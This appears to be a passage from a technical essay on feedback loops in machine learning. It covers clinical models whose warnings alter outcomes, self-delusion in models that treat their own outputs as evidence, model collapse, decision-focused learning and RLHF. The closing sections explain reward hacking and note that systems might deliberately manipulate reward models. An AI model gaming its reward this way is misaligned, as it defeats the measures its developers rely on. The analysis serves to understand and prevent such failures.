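Retraining would lower the prediction to 20 per cent. If doctors give the extra treatment only when the predicted risk is above 30 per cent, it stops after one retraining and restarts after the next, as the tutoring did in the previous section. If they give it whenever the predicted risk is above 15 per cent, the treatment continues and the prediction stays correct. But the prediction is now of the risk with treatment, and a doctor who mistakes it for the risk without treatment may withhold the fluids that keep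 the risk low.

A hospital might also abandon a useful model because it seems to be failing. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated extra treatment in response to a published model's warnings. The measured AUC dropped significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though the model's true performance had not changed. In further simulations, they measured the share of warnings that were followed by the predicted event. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the measured share was off by about 65 per cent of its true value.

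They propose a correction:

true share = measured share − (model's effect on the event rate) / (share of patients warned)

Suppose the sepsis model warned 100 of 1,000 patients, and the extra treatment prevented 20 events. The model's effect on the event rate is then −0.02, and the corrected share is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40 per cent, which matches the original prediction. In the simulations, the corrected estimates were close to the true values. However, the method needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and it assumes that the model influences doctors only through its warnings.

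### A simulation of retraining in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated these problems in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023), using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They altered some of the recorded outcomes to represent what might have happened if doctors had acted on a model's predictions.

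In the first scenario, the researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death in one period, and simulated its use in the next. They changed a fixed share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, retrained the model on the altered records, and reset its threshold so that it still caught 90 per cent of deaths. After one retraining, the model lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of survivors who correctly get no warning.

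These losses are relative. The study's preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives the absolute figures. In the Boston data, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 when treatment prevented only 5 per cent of the correctly predicted deaths, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 for every 100 survivors. Performance roughly stabilised after two or three retrainings. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 if treatment prevented no deaths, 0.48 if it prevented 5 per cent of those correctly predicted and 0.41 if it prevented half.

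The damage is surprisingly large for so small an intervention. If 100 of 1,000 patients died and the model caught 90 of them, a 5 per cent rate would change only four or five records. One reason may be that these simulations also changed 1 per cent of correctly predicted survivals to deaths, to represent patients neglected by staff because of a low risk score. At a specificity of 0.44, that would change about four more records. These patients look healthy, so the model has to flag many more healthy-looking people to keep catching 90 per cent of deaths. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining damaged the model even with little or no neglect, but the figures above come from simulations that included it.

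The second scenario showed that one model can affect the training data for another. The researchers simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. Preventing some of those injuries also prevented deaths, which lowered the new model's specificity by 8 to 15 per cent.

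In the third scenario, the hospital used both models at once. When doctors acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other prediction became out of date. Accuracy fell by 1 to 28 per cent, depending on how often doctors followed the models.

Vaid and colleagues also tested remedies for the first two scenarios. One was to give the model data on which patients had received care because of a prediction, but the model tended to rely too heavily on it. The other was to remove those patients from the training data, which left fewer examples of the outcome the model needed to learn. Neither fully restored performance, and the researchers concluded that no single method of updating seems to work everywhere. Their simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from tabular data. They also had to assume how often doctors would follow the models and how well treatments would work,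 which hospitals rarely know in advance.

### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

The hospital in the opening example already had the data it needed before the rule took effect. Of every 100 patients in group A, 50 were treated and 15 of them survived, while 5 of the 50 untreated patients survived. A model that predicted survival separately with and without treatment would have given 30 and 10 per cent for group A, and would have shown that treatment made no difference in group B. Medical researchers call this method prediction under intervention, and it would also have settled the tutoring decisions.

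The comparison is fair because who got the treatment depended on whether equipment was available. More often, doctors choose whom to treat based on how ill patients are. Suppose that half of group A are severely ill, that the treatment raises everyone's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, and that doctors mostly give it to the severely ill.

| Patients in group A | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
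|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 | 8 (20%) | 10 | 0 (0%) |
| Less ill | 10 | 4 (40%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All | 50 | 12 (24%) | 50 | 8 (16%) |

The treatment now seems to add only 8 points. An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can compare patients within each row and find the true benefit of 20 points. Averaging the two rows gives 30 per cent with treatment and 10 per cent without. If nobody recorded how ill the patients were, the analyst can't make this correction.

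For the same reason, adding treatment to an ordinary model as another feature isn't enough. Ansari and colleagues note that treatment often raises the predicted risk in such models. Hospitals therefore need to record both the treatment and the doctors' reasons for choosing it. Even then, no test can confirm that the records include every reason that also affects the outcome. The problem is harder when treatment changes over time, because earlier treatment affects a patient's condition, which then influences later treatment.

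The AI Clinician used past records to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Patients whose doctors had given doses similar to those it recommended died less often. *Precision medicine in sepsis* (2026) cautions that this association doesn't show that following the system improves outcomes, and calls for randomised comparisons of any treatment recommendation.

Getting the necessary data on both options also becomes harder once the hospital withholds the treatment from all of group A. The hospital can use its old records for a while, but they won't reflect later improvements in the treatment.

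### Testing the policy

A trial can measure whether using a model helps patients. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which hospitals or teams get access to the model, then compare the outcomes of all their patients. In the opening example, 10 per cent of group A would survive where doctors used the rule, against 20 per cent elsewhere. A trial would have a good chance of detecting that difference with about 200 group A patients on each side, or more if outcomes vary between hospitals. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

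If a trial isn't feasible, hospitals can sometimes learn from how they introduce a model. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, suggest comparing sites that start using it at different times, or patients just above and just below a treatment threshold, who are similar but receive different care. The second comparison measures the treatment's effect only near the threshold, so it might reveal little about patients with a much worse outlook.

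*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) recommends designing such studies as if they were trials. Researchers would specify in advance which patients are eligible, when follow-up begins and what doctors do after a warning. A model used to call a doctor to the bedside and one that leads a hospital to withdraw treatment need separate evaluations, even if they have the same AUC.

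Hospitals can also withhold the model's predictions from doctors in some cases. In a silent deployment, the model runs on current patients but doctors don't see its output, so its predictions can't affect care. This tests accuracy under existing practice, but not whether acting on the predictions would help. After launch, the hospital could keep hiding the output for randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put those patients at risk once the model is part of standard care.

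*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using cases in which doctors had no AI advice or treated the patient despite a predicted poor outcome. Patients treated despite such a prediction may be unusual, since a doctor who overrides a model may have noticed a strength that the records omit. Doctors' own forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, so data from before the model was introduced may have the same problem.

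All these methods are easier if hospitals record each prediction and what followed. Poursoltan and colleagues list what to log, including whether the clinician acknowledged the alert, how they responded and how long they took. With these records, a hospital can check whether a falling AUC coincides with doctors acting on more warnings. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to promptly start tracking the affected patients.

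### Legitimate uses of ordinary prediction

Krishnadas and colleagues go further and call prediction models potentially futile or harmful if they don't estimate the effects of treatment. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) reply in *Precision psychiatry* that this is overstated, because a forecast can be useful without showing what would happen under a different treatment. Patients may want to know their outlook under current care, and researchers can use forecasts to select participants for a trial.

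Ordinary predictions can also identify people who need more help. The OxMIV tool estimates the risk that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. Seyedsalehi and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use it to offer high-risk patients further assessment, more frequent appointments or help with substance misuse and unstable housing. If an intervention is known to reduce risk on average, a clinician may not need to estimate its effect on each patient to decide who should be offered it first.

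They agree that choosing between treatments requires causal methods, and that developers should state which risk a model predicts. In the opening example, 20 per cent was a correct estimate of survival under past care, but the hospital took it as evidence that treatment was futile. Offering extra help to high-risk patients is safer than withdrawing treatment from them, although those at highest risk do not always benefit most. Even a forecast meant only to inform patients can start a feedback loop if it influences their treatment decisions.

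## Systems that treat their own outputs as evidence

In the loops described so far, a decision changed the data through events in the world, such as a patrol discovering a crime or a patient going without treatment. A system that generates sequences, such as a language model, has a shorter loop. Each word or action it produces becomes part of the input for the next one, even if its weights never change. Its text may also end up in the training data of later models. In both cases, a model that learned from other people's choices can treat its own output as another of those choices.

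### A guess that turns into a certainty

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a game with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. In these recordings, every opened box contains the prize.

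Now the model plays. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1 at random. To predict what comes next, it treats this choice like any other entry in a recording and applies Bayes' rule:

P(prize in 1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the chance that an expert would open box 1 if the prize were there, and the 0 is the chance that the expert would open it if the prize were in box 2. The model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, but half the time the box holds a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

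The correct calculation leaves out the expert's chances, because a random pick of box 1 is equally likely wherever the prize is:

P(prize in 1 | do(box 1 opened)) = ½

The "do" marks an intervention, a value that someone set instead of observing. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference using the example of a garden sprinkler. A running sprinkler is evidence about the season, because people water more at some times of year than at others. Someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season from seeing it run, but the pavement still gets slippery.

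The prize's location is a hidden confounder because it influenced both the expert's choice and the result but is missing from the recordings. In the hospital example, the hidden confounder was the severity of a patient's illness, which influenced both treatment and survival.

Fallible experts cause the same error. Ortega and colleagues' second example has five slot machines, one that pays out 75 per cent of the time and four that pay out 25 per cent of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing.

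| Event | Chance if machine 3 is best | Chance if another machine is best | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert plays machine 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Machine 3 pays nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/3 |

A model that counts its own choice as evidence multiplies the two ratios, so its odds on machine 3 against any other machine double after a failure. Its probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20 to 33 per cent. If it counted only the failure, the probability would fall to 8 per cent.

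In one simulated run, a model that mistakenly treated its own choices as evidence played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show. When the model treated its choices as interventions instead, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. The corrected method is Thompson sampling, one of the exploration methods that keep a learner from abandoning a good option too early.

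### Teaching a model to discount its own choices

The fix that Ortega and colleagues propose is a training method called counterfactual teaching. In the box game, it works as follows:

1. The model predicts which box the expert would open.
2. It picks a box at random according to that prediction, and its pick goes into its record of the game.
3. The expert reveals which box it would have opened, and the training penalises the model for giving that box a low probability.
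4. The game continues from the model's own pick, and the model learns to predict what is inside in the ordinary way.

The model's picks are independent of the prize's location, so it finds the prize half the time and learns to predict a probability of one half.

The method needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and is present during training, because recordings alone are not enough. If the expert opened box 2 in a recording and the model picks box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording in which the expert opened box 1 can't fill the gap, because the prize was in a different place in that game. Adding more recordings doesn't help. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

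The problem disappears if the model's input includes everything the expert's choices depended on. It is small if later observations are informative enough to outweigh the false evidence. If the best slot machine paid out 95 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent, a failure would divide the odds on machine 3 by 19, which more than cancels the factor of 6. One failure would then lower the model's probability for machine 3 from 20 to about 7 per cent.

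### Evidence from language models

People who write about a research paper usually know who wrote it, so the name they give is good evidence of who the author is. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a language model unsure of the author may guess "Maxwell", then treat its own guess as evidence and continue writing as if Maxwell were the author.

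They tested the mechanism directly, though only in a small transformer playing a game. To open a lock, the player had to set 15 switches to a secret code. Ten positions were the same in every game and five changed. The experts in the training games knew the whole code, so they always opened the lock. The model could learn only the ten fixed positions, yet it predicted success after flipping the other five switches at random.

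Douglas and colleagues then trained the model on its own games, labelling each one a failure if the lock stayed shut. Their measure of delusion, the gap between the model's predictions of success and the true chances, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because training could not reveal the five random positions. This remedy needed only an accurate record of whether the lock opened, not an expert.

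Studies of full-size language models have found related effects. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. If anything, confidence should be higher for the user's answer, because it might reflect something the user knows, while the model's own answer gives it no new information. Presenting the answer as the user's made the models' confidence more accurate without retraining.

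To discount its own words, a model must first tell them apart from other people's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models can do this, at least implicitly. They measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its predictions on a few possible next words. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions. The one base model in this comparison, which had learned only to predict text, showed no such difference. The lower entropy means that the chat models made more confident predictions when reading their own answers, but the experiments don't show whether they discount their own words as evidence about the world.

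He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a statistical sign of unjustified confidence. If someone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, nobody can predict the direction of the next change from the current belief alone. They therefore fitted the line

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

to many questions, using a second model to judge how strongly the first one endorsed a claim before and after reasoning. M should be zero. If it were 0.1, a claim that started at 80 per cent would gain 5 points more on average than one that started at 30 per cent. He and colleagues found positive values to be widespread across models and subjects, and higher values went with less accurate forecasts. A model that took its own opening statement as evidence would produce this pattern, but so would one that had learned from people to argue for its first opinion.

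None of these three studies controls what the writers of the training text knew, so they cannot isolate the hidden confounder. Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as the next step for their own experiments.

### How small mistakes accumulate in imitation

A system that imitates experts can also fail when nothing is hidden from it. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of good drivers, who almost always stay in the middle of the lane. A small error takes the car towards the edge, which the recordings rarely show, so it is more likely to err again and drift further.

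In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates. If the learner errs at rate ε in situations that the expert reaches, and each wrong step adds at most 1 to the loss, then over T steps the learner's loss can exceed the expert's by up to εT². This is because an error can begin at any of the T steps, with probability ε each time, and can spoil up to T steps. If the learner recovers from each error at once, the extra loss is only about εT.

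With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the two figures are 100 and 1. The first is the highest cost possible in 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing. The table compares it with the exact average cost for a learner that gets every step wrong after its first error.

| Steps | Upper limit, εT² | Average wrong steps without recovery | Average with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
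| 20 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |

Doubling the task from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps if the learner can't recover.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in 2011, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let this policy act, perhaps sharing control with the expert in early rounds, and record the situations it reaches.
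3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the combined data, and repeat from step 2.
6. At the end, keep the policy that performs best in testing.

The car now gets examples of how to steer back from the edge of the lane. The extra loss is at most about uεT, where u is the most loss that a single error can add if the expert takes over afterwards. When errors can be corrected with little loss, this limit grows in proportion to T, the number of steps. If one error can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the limit is εT² again.

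The guarantee also assumes that some policy of the chosen type can match the expert's answers in all the situations collected, and that the training method has the no-regret property that Farina and Perdomo used for predictions that change their own outcomes. The practical demands may be harder to meet, because someone must let an unreliable policy drive and the expert must say how they would steer a car they aren't controlling.

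In both DAgger and counterfactual teaching, an expert shows what to do in situations that the learner has created, but the two methods address different problems. Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, since a perfect imitator never leaves familiar situations. Counterfactual teaching addresses the delusion caused by a hidden variable, which remains no matter how well the learner predicts the expert.

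*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a car that learns to drive by imitating an expert, using images of the road and the dashboard. The brake light on the dashboard comes on when the expert brakes, and the expert usually keeps braking for a moment, so the car may learn to brake whenever the light is on. Once the car brakes for any reason, the light comes on and makes it keep braking. DAgger, which trains the car on what the expert would do in the situations the car reaches, could correct this if the camera shows the hazards, because the expert would release the brake on a clear road.

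### Errors in a language model's own history

Language models have a similar difficulty with long tasks. If a model had a fixed 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, it would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it would complete about 693 steps with the same odds. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that the probability doesn't stay fixed. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running sum as new words arrived. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

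To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a history without errors, but they also got worse as errors increased. Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in more realistic tests of language-model agents, including an online shopping test.

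The researchers' explanation is that these models learned to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. This is a kind of delusion, since the model takes the history as evidence of how competent its author is. But the invented errors also made the running sum wrong, so the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

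Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the input helped models that don't reason, but telling the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning may help less with open questions. He and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made models more likely to entrench their first opinion, perhaps because such questions have no calculation to redo.

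### Losing rare cases over generations of training

Ortega and colleagues warned that if a model's text enters the corpus from which it later learns, relearning will confirm its delusions. Even a model with no delusions can lose information this way. Suppose that a phrase appears in 1 of every 1,000 documents, that a model has learned this rate exactly, and that the next model trains only on 1,000 documents that the first one generated. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is

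0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model trained on data without the phrase won't produce it, so the loss is permanent. After ten such generations, there is about an 84 per cent chance that the phrase has disappeared. Its average frequency over many repetitions is still 1 in 1,000, because it becomes more common in the few cases where it survives.

The same thing happens with a continuous quantity. Suppose a system fits the mean and variance of a normal distribution to 100 samples, draws 100 new samples from the fitted distribution, and repeats. Each estimate of the variance is right on average, but a few large increases balance many small decreases, so the variance typically shrinks. After 100 generations, the median variance is a little over a third of the original. If the mean stayed in place, values more than three original standard deviations from it would then occur less than once in a million samples,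 compared with about once in 370 at the start. But the mean also wanders, typically by about one original standard deviation.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They proved that, with a fixed number of samples per generation, the variance in the Gaussian example tends to zero and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. They attributed collapse to sampling error, models that are too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training procedures.

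They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Without any original text, later models predicted real text less well, though they still learned part of the task. These models increasingly produced text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably removed some of the variety before any retraining.

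### Why keeping the original data helps

In the experiment without original text, each generation discarded all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. The rare phrase can't disappear then, because the document containing it stays in the training data.

The Gaussian example shows how large the difference can be when the variance is known and each generation estimates only the mean. If new samples replace the old ones, every generation adds an error of the same size. If the new samples join the old ones in a growing pool, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data, so its error counts for a tenth as much. The table gives the expected squared error of the mean as a share of the original variance.

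| Data used for the estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The 100 real samples only | 0.010 |
| Pool of real and generated samples after 100 generations | 0.016 |
| Latest generated samples only, after 100 generations | 1.0 |

The pool prevents collapse, but the estimate from it is still worse than the one from the real samples alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports the same drawback of accumulation for generative models.

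### How much new human text is enough

New human text can also repair damage that has already happened. Hardt extends his analysis of retraining to language models, with human text as the stable signal. Let P* be the distribution of the next word in human text, P(t) the model's distribution in round t, and λ the share of generated text in the next training set. If the model fits its training data perfectly,

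P(t+1) − P* = λ (P(t) − P*)

If 10 per cent of the text is human-written, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error. A model that had lost the rare phrase completely would reach 65 per cent of the correct frequency after ten rounds.

Even if the human share shrinks towards zero, the error still tends to zero over many rounds as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and half of the initial error remains forever.

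Keeping all the old generated text makes the correction much slower. If humans wrote 10 per cent of the text added to a pool each round, the error eventually shrinks as t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. With equal amounts of human and generated text, halving it takes four times as many. Keeping everything protects a developer against sudden losses but slows recovery from errors already in the pool.

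Hardt's result assumes unlimited data in each round, which removes the sampling error that made the phrase disappear. His formula implies that a model trained only on its own output would never change. Sampling error matters a great deal for rare cases. If each generation trains on 100 human documents and 900 generated ones, the phrase's long-run average frequency is correct, but the phrase is missing from about two thirds of the training sets, compared with 37 per cent if all 1,000 documents were human.

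This may explain why others are less optimistic about small amounts of human data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that a small, fixed share is not enough, and concludes from a geometric analysis that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. The amount needed probably depends on whether a developer cares about average performance or rare cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls continued use of human data the standard mitigation, and warns that relying on a few sources of generated data makes a model more fragile. These measures are harder to apply if developers collect text from the web and can't tell which of it people wrote.

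### When a model's own output is useful training data

In the collapse experiments, models were trained on the unfiltered outputs of earlier models. Training on outputs that have passed a test is different, because the test adds information from outside the model. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

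Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. When researchers train a model on these games and ask it to play like a winner, it also starts with a heart two thirds of the time. This is a poor choice, because the model would always win after a diamond. Its predictions are correct for the random players, who often waste a good start, but wrong for its own play.

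Each round of retraining the model on its own winning games doubles its odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then to 2:1 and 4:1. In a similar experiment with noughts and crosses, two rounds of training on the model's own games raised its average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

This kind of selection doesn't preserve variety. In the card game, the model eventually stops starting with a heart, which is correct because starting with a diamond is always better. If developers select essays or programs in the same way, unusual ones can disappear too, unless the test rewards whatever makes them valuable.

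## Learning an objective first and optimising it afterwards

The third condition for harmless separation is that the learner weights its errors by how much they matter to the decision. This condition can fail even without feedback, as it did for the lender whose more accurate model led to worse loans. The problem gets harder when the learner has to estimate what people want, because nobody will later measure the true answer.

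### Small errors that change a decision

Suppose a driver can choose between two routes that take 10 and 11 minutes. One model estimates 10.9 and 10.8 minutes, and another estimates 15 and 16. The squared errors add up to 0.85 for the first model and 50 for the second. But the driver would choose the slower route using the first model and the faster route using the second.

Operations researchers call this arrangement predict-then-optimise: a model predicts unknown costs, and a solver finds the best decision for the predicted costs. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed judging the model by its decision loss instead of its prediction error:

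decision loss = cᵀw*(ĉ) − cᵀw*(c)

Here c lists the true costs, ĉ lists the predicted costs, and w* is the decision the solver makes for a given list. The first term is the true cost of the decision based on the predictions, and the second is the lowest cost possible. The driver's decision loss is 1 minute with the first model and 0 with the second.

It is hard to train a model on this loss directly. Most training methods follow the slope of the loss, but the decision loss changes only when the decision does, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a substitute, the SPO+ loss:

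SPO+ loss = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀw + 2ĉᵀw*(c) − cᵀw*(c)

If the model predicts p minutes for the 10-minute route and q for the 11-minute one, this simplifies to the larger of 0 and 1 + 2(p − q).

| Predictions | Squared error | Decision loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 and 10.8 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10.4 and 10.6 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 15 and 16 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The SPO+ loss is never below the decision loss. It falls steadily as the predicted gap moves in the right direction, and reaches zero once the prediction puts the faster route ahead by half a minute. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean, a learner that knows the full distribution also minimises the decision loss when it minimises the SPO+ loss.

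### When decision-focused training helps

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the benefit with 20 observations of two routes whose costs follow curves, which the learner must approximate with straight lines. Lines fitted by least squares stay close to the data but cross far from the point where the better route changes. Training on the decision loss instead produces lines that fit the data very poorly but identify the better route in all 20 cases. In the paper's experiments, the advantage generally grew as the model became less able to represent the true costs. When those costs were highly nonlinear, a linear model trained on the decision loss beat random forests, a much more flexible method.

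Turning predictions into decisions discards information, which *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives as another reason why estimating first works better when the model can represent the truth. If the solver picks the 10-minute route, the decision loss is zero whether the other route takes 11 minutes or 30, but a squared-error learner uses the exact time.

Liu also points out that a solver needs only an accurate estimate of the average cost when the total cost is linear in the unknown quantities. In stocking decisions, however, even a perfect forecast of average demand can lead to a poor choice. Suppose a bakery will sell either 50 or 150 loaves with equal probability, each unsold loaf costs 1, and each missed sale costs 9. Baking the average of 100 loaves costs 250 on average, while baking 150 costs only 50.

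Decision-focused training also takes more computation, because the solver may have to solve the problem again for every example at every training step. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) uses the optimisation problem's dual variables to guide training, so the solver runs less often. *PolyStepOR* (2026) trains by comparing decisions by their objective values, so it doesn't need the optimal ones.

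Another drawback is that the model may fail when the options change. If a third route opens that takes 12 minutes, and the model predicts this correctly but still predicts 15 and 16 for the others, the driver will take the new route and lose 2 minutes compared with the faster of the original two. A model trained for one decision can be useless for another, so the organisation can't reuse it as freely as separation would normally allow.

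A decision-focused learner accounts for how its output will be used, but usually not for how the resulting actions affect later data. It also needs someone to record the true costs eventually. This is possible when the cost is a driver's journey time, but no instrument measures how good an answer to a question was.

### Learning human preferences in two stages

Developers of language models often get around this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the first stage, people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a score r, usually by assuming that

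P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A response that scores 2 points more than another should therefore win 88 per cent of comparisons. In the second stage, the developer trains the language model, now the policy, to produce high-scoring responses. The developer usually limits or penalises how far the policy moves from its starting point.

This is a separated system. The reward model is trained as if the set of responses were fixed, although the second stage will use its scores to change which responses the policy produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that accurate predictions on the original responses do not guarantee good behaviour once the policy produces responses that were rare or absent in the preference data.

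### Why optimisation finds the reward model's errors

Errors do limited damage if they are only noise. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, and both average zero. The expected quality of a response with a given score is then

score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of any increase in the score is a real improvement in the responses, so more optimisation never makes them worse.

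Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses at exactly their true quality, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining response uses a trick to score 10, although its true quality is −5. The system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score.

| Responses generated | Chance that one uses the trick | Average score of the chosen response | Average true quality |
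|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |

The reward model is the same in every row, and a test on 100 random responses would probably find no error. The search has more chances to find the trick, and it selects the trick whenever it finds it. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to capture.

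Real reward models have similar faults. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Milder overrating can also harm training. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a mediocre score for a bad response can stall a policy near that response if the score is above the policy's current average.

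### Measured overoptimisation curves

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against each small model and checked the results with the gold model.

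They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of responses have moved from the original policy's. With d as its square root, the true reward followed two simple formulas:

- choosing the best of n responses: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. In the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after testing up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

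Larger reward models and more data led to better results, though there was very little improvement with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. A KL divergence penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point but did not give a higher true reward at the same distance. The researchers cautioned that this finding could depend on their training settings.

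Using a gold model let Gao and colleagues measure the decline, but it left out a source of error. Human judges can prefer a response that only appears to do what they want, and comparison with a gold model doesn't reveal this. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

### How far to optimise with a given amount of data

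Those experiments did not produce a clear rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. When there are few comparisons, moving further from the original policy only adds a risk of overoptimisation, and when K is small, extra comparisons don't help. Developers should therefore raise K in proportion to log M.

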